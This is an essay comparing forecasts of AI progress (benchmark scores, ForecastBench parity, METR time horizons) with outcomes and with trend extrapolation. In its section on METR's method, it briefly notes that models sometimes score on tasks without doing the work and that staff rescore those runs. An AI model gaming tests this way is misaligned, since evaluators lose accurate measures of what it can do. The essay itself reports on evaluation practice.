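Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules score well on questions like these. For example, a rule that ignores the risk of nuclear war scores well as long as there is no nuclear war. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly answers 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and one who answers 0% has an expected score of 0.05, so the correct forecast improves the expected score by only 0.0025 per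 question. Over 20 unrelated questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who always answered 0% gets a perfect score.

The overall result also combines every subject, and the results for AI differed from the rest. In climate technology, forecasters expected too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

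Superforecasters came closer on both climate questions because they expected less to happen. On AI, the same caution made them the less accurate group.

### The tournament's AI questions

Four of the questions that now have answers concerned AI test results. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was the Olympiad gold medal. The two groups gave these probabilities to what then happened:

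| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, together they would have favoured the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they were related, so the real figure is probably much closer to the 4 to 1 from the Olympiad question alone.

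In 2022, only MMLU had enough history to fit a trend line, which is too little evidence to conclude that trend lines would have done better than the forecasters. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in September 2020, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022. In log-odds, these scores are −0.25, 0.41 and 0.73. The best-fitting line rises 0.61 a year and reaches 2.02 in June 2024, which converts back to 88%. The best score published by then was about 90%.

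That is impressive for three points covering 18 months, but some of it must be luck. A straight line through the raw percentages gives 99% for the same date. Still, a forecaster using the standard conversion with no other knowledge would have expected roughly the score that superforecasters thought very unlikely.

MATH had only two useful scores. The paper that introduced the test reported 6.9% in March 2021, and Google's Minerva reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022. Extending that rise in log-odds gives 98% for mid-2024, about ten points above the best result by then. Nobody could have put a margin of error on the 98%, because two scores are enough to calculate a slope but not to estimate the noise. QuALITY was about six months old when the tournament opened, and the paper that introduced it had reported 55.4% for its best model and 93.5% for humans, which left only one AI score and so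 no slope to extend. The Olympiad had no series of AI results to extend.

The participants also departed from trends that did exist. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* put some of their answers into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will transform the economy. Their forecasts of spending growth and algorithmic progress differed radically from the historical trends Epoch AI uses by default. Their own dates for transformative AI were also much later than those the model produced from their inputs. So they were not applying one consistent picture of progress, although a forecaster may have good reasons to distrust a model.

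### An earlier contest and a pair of odds

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests as of June 30, 2022. For MATH, the combined forecast was 12.7%, but Minerva's score of 50.3% came out as the contest period ended. For MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. Forecasters slightly underestimated the score on a video-recognition test, at 73% against 75%, and overestimated the score on recognising images altered to fool the program, at about 70% against 67%.

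Steinhardt had found the same forecasters surprisingly bold, because they expected MATH scores above 50% by 2025. AI passed 50% three years early. This result doesn't favour trend extrapolation, though, because 6.9% was the only useful score on MATH when the contest opened, and a no-change forecast would have been even further off than the forecasters were.

Minerva's result was public for most of the 2022 tournament, so participants knew that forecasters had just underestimated the top score on the MATH benchmark by nearly 38 points. They still gave low probabilities to the next large rise in scores.

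The best-known forecasts of Olympiad gold come from an argument about whether AI progresses smoothly or in jumps. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly smooth progress, gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected jumps, gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have the ability by then. If we take his forecast as 16%, he gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, which is only slight evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. His Brier score is then 0.71, and Christiano's is 0.85. The tournament's experts gave almost exactly 8% the following year, so Christiano's view of smooth progress did not make his forecast unusually low.

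### A survey of people who expected fast progress

AI Digest, which explains AI progress, surveyed people on their predictions for the end of 2025 and got 421 responses, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. The respondents knew the trends well, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less.

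OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores. The table uses the scores after o3. The last two columns compare the median forecast's error with that of a no-change forecast.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
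| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a model starts with, and 1 is the score of human experts.

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five tests, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. In 2022, by contrast, individual forecasters did worse than the no-change forecast. The questions were about fast-moving scores, for which a no-change forecast is easy to beat, and the forecasters had to predict only a year ahead.

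The FrontierMath forecast came very close to the outcome because two errors partly cancelled. Before o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the outcome, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI measured the outcome and never got more than 18.7% from o3. A trend line from the starting figure to the outcome would therefore have mixed two ways of measuring.

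The outcomes for two other tests are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests.

### Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and revenue

Few people explained their Cybench forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the miss in the explanations it had. Some forecasters noted that the test was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at cyberattacks invites scrutiny. That was a specific reason to forecast below the trend and could have been right, but the companies reported the scores anyway.

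On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters argued for rapid progress because reasoning models suit coding problems, companies work hard to raise their scores on this test, and scores usually climb quickly in the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were correct and finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%. It doubts that faulty questions explain the whole gap.

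Forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by almost three times as many percentage points as they overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score. The two errors are closer in size when measured in log-odds. Forecasters expected a rise of about 1.1 on each test, but the actual rise was about half that on SWE-bench Verified (0.5) and about twice that on Cybench (2.1).

A published trend forecast for SWE-bench Verified can be compared with theirs. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues extrapolated the ratings that chatbots earn in head-to-head votes by users, then converted the projected ratings into test scores. They chose this method after checking how well six methods predicted the scores of 38 past models. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% at the beginning of 2026, but warned that this might be too low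 because the method ignored recent gains from letting models think for longer.

The formula predicted 87%, the forecasters predicted 88%, and the actual result was 80.9%. The formula's one-point advantage is no reason to prefer it. Both forecasts were too high by similar amounts, so averaging them would not have helped.

The survey's largest miss was on revenue. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the combined total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year.

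The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure that forecasters saw. Applying the same multiple to the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, still $8.6 billion short. The old data therefore explain about 40% of the miss in dollars, and underestimated growth explains the rest. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than the two- to threefold annual trend that many respondents extended. Even from the correct start, that trend gives at most $19.2 billion.

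By contrast, the forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The share in 2024 was 0.4% to 0.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the 80% expected. For revenue, only 58% did, so forecasters had a much poorer sense of how uncertain revenue was.

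### Does accuracy over one year support a longer forecast?

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from a group that worked on the survey, suggests that, on a naive reading, these results put AI on track to reach human level in 2030, since the forecasters were about right on test scores and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. But people who expected human-level AI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner. In Epoch AI's analysis they did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be chance. If both groups predict next year's scores equally well, we can't use those scores to tell which group is right about 2030.

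In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other long-term disasters.

Experts outside the AI Digest audience still underestimated AI progress in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

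A reader's comment on that article makes the miss look less dramatic, because the set had only 15 problems, each worth 6.7 points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had forecast the equivalent of two for 2026, and on such a small set a model could solve three more than that without being enormously better. But the small set doesn't justify their forecast for 2030, which was only five problems after five more years of progress.

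### When would AI match the superforecasters?

The other published trend forecast that people can now check is about forecasting. Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024 to compare AI systems with people on questions about future events. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty because the AI systems and the people mostly answer different questions.

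In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best score by any model had been improving by about 0.016 a year. They extended this trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They contrasted this with guesses of 10 to 15 years by the election forecaster Nate Silver and one to two years by the economist Tyler Cowen.

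GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and was 0.020 behind. At 0.016 a year, closing that gap would take 1.25 years, which points to May 2026. The fitted trend line gives a later date because GPT-4.5 was ahead of the line.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the judgement forecasts that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The straight-line extrapolation had been public since October. One superforecaster explained the later date by saying, "The last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI".

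In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If this counts as the milestone, the trend line's date was four months too late, well within its interval, and Cowen was right. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is harder to score because they were asked when AI would beat the benchmark, and the July result was only a statistical tie.

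### Objections to the parity result

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison is unfair because the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. The institute accepts this last point and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

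The objection is fair, but a contest with fresh human forecasts points the same way. Metaculus regularly pits a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would mean a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
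| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten finished above every individual bot.

These scores are a reason to be cautious about the ForecastBench line. In mid-2025 only the first four were available, and the line through them falls by 3.5 points a quarter. Extending it would have predicted that the bots would keep dropping further behind, but less than a year later they had almost closed the gap. Judgement had trouble with this too. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026)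 says that this was probably true at the time but that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions, and that price is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, later reanalysed more than 400,000 forecasts on these questions and found that 442 of the 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate.

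Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Cassi's adjusted Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Since the superforecasters also saw the market prices, this weakens the claim that parity comes only from copying the market. But it also means the human score on this half of the benchmark depends on a small improvement over the market on only 57 questions.

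The published scale has also changed. In March 2026 the institute started reporting scores on an index from 0 to 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported the superforecasters' lead on market questions that spring as 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score was 75.6, although it was still based on their 2024 forecasts. Dominus traces the fall to the mix of questions, which changed the index's reference point. A trend forecaster using the published numbers would have mistaken this change of scale for a change in ability, as with the chess ratings that the Swedish association lowered.

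In a comment on the October article, a reader told the Forecasting Research Institute that it was unfair to compare one AI model with the median of a whole group. The median forecast is harder to beat than a typical member's, but the complaint applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines several models.

One weakness of the October line as a trend forecast is that most of the models behind it answered from a simple prompt with no access to news, while Cassi's system searches for current information and breaks each question into parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that such help is equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models. By that figure, models without help would reach parity around April 2027, five months after the line's date instead of four months before it. In either case the forecast was good, and closer than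 most of the guesses.

### Which way the errors went

Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and the programming question produced 14 joint forecasts of AI test results, of which 12 were too low. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low and the questions were unrelated, 12 or more would be too low less than 1% of the time. The questions are related, so the true probability is higher.

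The errors varied much more in size than in direction. Forecasters missed MATH by 38 points in 2021, when the benchmark had almost no past results. Two of the twelve low forecasts in 2025 were so close to the actual results that their direction hardly matters, and both came from a group that followed AI closely and forecast one year ahead.

The trend lines missed in both directions. They were about two points too low on MMLU, ten points too high on MATH and six points too high on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted parity on ForecastBench four months too late, were far too low for revenue, and sloped the wrong way on the Metaculus contest. Only the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and ForecastBench were public before the outcome, and hindsight always helps a little in choosing the scale for a line drawn afterwards.

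Because the errors in judgement mostly went one way, a larger panel would not have removed them. Raising every forecast by a fixed amount would have improved the forecasts for most of the AI tests but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified, public concern and carbon capture. A forecaster correcting for this bias should therefore adjust only AI scores that are already rising fast, and first check whether the panel has already used the trend. On SWE-bench Verified it apparently had, so the only error left to correct was the one the panel and the trend shared.

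## The time-horizon trend and the people who forecast it

Most of the tests in these contests were only a few years old, so forecasters had little past progress to extrapolate. METR's time horizon covers models released since 2019, and several people have published forecasts of it. A trend line through these data gives very different forecasts depending on its starting year.

### From timed humans to a curve

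METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. To measure a task's length, it usually pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to finish it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow one. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

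The model attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which it found a way to score without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. They then fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human t hours. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

The odds that a model succeeds at a task of length t are (h / t)^b, where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are even when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has even odds on a two-hour task and odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

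In METR's early data, the two horizons were about this far apart, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). They doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 days at 50% and every 213 days at 80%. If a model could do a task half the time, a model released 14 months later could do it four times out of five.

By April 2026 the record was about 12 hours at 50% and an hour and a half at 80%, a gap of three doublings instead of two. The gap can widen without models becoming less reliable. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that both figures come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. A model that improves only on the longest tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does short tasks as well as before.

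People often misread time horizons. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a human would need, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's test tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from tests are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

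### Which years to take the trend from

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. They wrote that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work.

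Extrapolating from OpenAI's o3 makes their prediction more exact. That model, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in early 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in the spring of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

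| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold in a year, and those that double every 89 days grow 17-fold. Recent models barely change the long-run figure because GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the early end of the line, and METR reused its old estimates for both. The new tasks had a larger effect on the line since 2023, because they lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. So part of the apparent acceleration between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks, although growth since 2024 is much faster than the long-run rate in both.

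The faster rate has held up since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, based on METR's data as of October 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, which is one reason to doubt the acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If recent models had been moving through the easier range, their horizons would have grown quickly without unusual progress.

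But horizons grew faster over the hard stretch than over the easy one, so the doubling times probably understate how much progress sped up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 60 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 5.7 months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

### Two forecasts that were too fast for 2025

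Some people expected even faster growth. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found arguments for very rapid progress that year reasonably compelling. He had thought that companies' much higher spending on reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

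Greenblatt described a possible outcome, not a median forecast, so it can't be scored as a simple miss. It overestimated progress by 1.8 doublings, or by 1.2 using METR's later estimate for GPT-5. Models had passed the eight-hour mark by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. The arguments he had considered were therefore wrong about the date by at most six months.

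His reading of the trend in August 2025 is an equally useful test. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He also noted that the 2025 figure might come from a single jump when o3 was released, with progress since then closer to the old rate. Later models don't fit that explanation. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 214 minutes to about 12 hours in six months, doubling every three and a half months. But the data available in August were consistent with either explanation, so a forecaster who switched to the faster trend then would have risked extrapolating from a one-time jump.

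*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve that rises faster than an exponential. On an exponential curve every doubling takes the same time, while on this one each doubling is quicker than the last. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

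4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon would pass every finite length in a little over three years. An exponential curve never does this. Over the first few doublings, however, the two curves look much alike.

The *AI 2027* curve put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. In August of that year tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter called β-redex took this as strong evidence against the curve and could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear before the year ended. None did. In April 2026 the record was still only an hour and a half. But on May 8 METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 7.4 times GPT-5's, so a model just short of the one that the commenter had ruled out for 2025 arrived the following spring. (The new tasks probably account for some of the rise.)

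Even the May figure was below the level that *AI 2027* had projected for a date more than four months earlier. At four months per doubling, the record would have reached four hours around the end of June 2026, making the curve about six months early. The scenario has done better on how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues, who include some of its authors, calculated in November 2026 that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

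Cotra suggests a reason horizons might eventually grow faster than exponentially. An hour of debugging is hard to split between several people, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts, write down how they fit together, and work on them at the same time. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any length, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But she thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

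### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra had set her median for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. She also gave a range, with a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The record when she made the forecast was Opus 4.5's, from late November 2025, at just under five hours. Extending that record to the end of 2026 at each of METR's doubling times gives these results:

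| Trend taken from | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Her judgement raised the long-run forecast by about a fifth. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 would have tripled it, even with the old tasks, whose data were public when she wrote. Her forecast of 24 hours is close to what the trend since 2023 gives on the old tasks, so a forecaster could have reached nearly the same number by extrapolation alone.

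METR published the results from the new tasks two weeks after her forecast. Before METR had measured Opus 4.6, anyone who used those results to redraw the trend line from 2023 onward would have got a number above the top of her range.

On March 5, less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra judged it much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours. At the long-run rate, it would have been between six and seven hours. But the measurement was still consistent with the long-run rate, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

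Cotra also cited Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a human more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Given very precise instructions, AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that after ten more months agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks, and she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

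She reached that estimate by looking at what the newest model could do, which is the kind of evidence experts are supposed to add, but extrapolating only the trend since 2024 gives roughly the same result without it. She had originally given the recent trend too little weight, as Todd did when he set his forecasts for 2025 halfway between the old pace and the new one.

It may never be possible to tell which forecast, 24 hours or 100, was more accurate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon was two to three doublings longer, as with earlier records, it was between 12 and 25 hours. Cotra's January forecast for December may therefore have come true by May.

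### The expert panel of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the 80% horizon for the end of 2026 instead. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, which left 8.4 months until December 31. Extending the record at two different doubling times gives

seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) = 3.4 hours  
four months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 4) = 6.4 hours

The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours exactly matches the seven-month doubling trend, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours is almost the same. The public's 3 hours implies a doubling every 8.4 months. Trend extrapolation and expert judgement agreed here, but a trend line starting in a later year would have given a forecast nearly twice as high. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR published in November gives 7.5 hours, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives almost 11.

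Ordinary statistical error matters less than this choice. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 on the new tasks is 107 to 161 days. Starting from 1.5 hours, that gives 4.5 to 7.8 hours at the end of the year. The experts' median is below 4.5 hours, so they can't have simply extended the recent trend. They may have extended the older, better-known trend or expected the recent pace to slow.

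Their answers to the institute's other question suggest that many did expect a slowdown. The median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 implies one doubling every two and a half to three and a quarter years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies one every 10 to 20 months.

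This comparison is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. The second question also asked about tasks of eight hours or more, which some forecasters may have read as harder than a horizon of exactly eight hours. Even so, a gap of several years is hard to explain by wording alone. The experts' forecast roughly matches the trend for 2026 but clearly departs from it for 2030.

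METR published its figure for Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. With that figure, the record had more than doubled in the 18 days since the survey opened and was most of the way to the level the experts had expected in December. Their forecast would be right only if the record rose by another 10% and then stopped rising.

The jump also raises the trend forecasts. From 3.1 hours on May 8, the seven-month trend reaches 6.7 hours by the end of the year, almost twice its forecast from April. The 3.6-month trend reaches about 14 hours, and it passes the eight-hour mark in October 2026, more than three years before the experts' median date. Forecasts that start from the latest record depend heavily on whether a new model has just come out. Fitting a line through all the records makes them steadier, but slower to reflect faster growth.

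### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

All these forecasts start from horizons that METR can measure only roughly. Even the enlarged set has just 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. As a result, METR's estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 has an interval from under three hours to over 12.

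When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, there are few failures to fit its curve to, so small changes in the analysis move the result. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. A correction like that changes the slope of the trend as well as its level, but not by much, because 20% is only a third of a doubling and horizons have doubled about seven times since 2023.

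The human times are uncertain too, with errors in both directions. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long the tasks take an expert, because the people it hires know less about each project than someone who works on it every day. But it also averages only the successful attempts, and the people who gave up or got the answer wrong might have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

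The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. The panel predicted METR's published figure from an earlier one, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. But the same error would shift a forecast of when AI will be able to do a month of work. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves that date by more than eight months at the old pace and by about four months at the pace METR reported in November.

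An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR caused such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times recorded for the long tasks are shorter than the people who timed the easy ones would have needed, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Even with a reliable doubling time for past models, forecasters still have to choose which curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the horizons from the enlarged set of tasks. All four matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

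## Will the trend hold? Jumps, accelerations and stalls

When several curves fit past progress equally well, forecasters need another reason to expect the trend to continue or break. On one view, AI improves through many small steps taken by many people, so a single step rarely changes the total much. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT models, whose successive improvements were not very surprising given the extra computing power. On the other view, a new method or a sudden rise in spending can push progress above any extrapolated trend, as Yudkowsky thought had happened with AlphaGo. Hardly anyone denies that trends sometimes break, so the dispute is mainly about how often and by how much.

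### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised in 2020, looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measures each one in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The size of the jump is

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

The researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They classed a jump as clear only if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new record to fall well outside it.

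| | Any size from 10 years | 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with a jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a clear jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

These shares are too high to apply to an ordinary trend, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They started from around ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts (2019), and Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. Farmer and Lafond introduced the opposite bias into their cost data by keeping only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen.

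How often a trend jumps also depends on the type of measure. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships. The six trends that measured roughly how well a product did its job had only two jumps, both shorter than a century. A single AI test should therefore jump more often than an index that combines dozens of tests. The study found no jump of even ten years in image recognition or chess. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts as calling Go a particularly important case to check, but the study does not cover it.

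These counts are hard to turn into a probability for AI. Clear jumps of a century or more made up 1.4% of new records, but the average trend had only one such jump per thousand years. The Epoch Capabilities Index had 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026. The rate per record gives a 17% chance of such a jump in that period, and the rate per year gives 0.2%. The two estimates differ because AI companies set a record about every seven weeks, while some of the older records stood for centuries.

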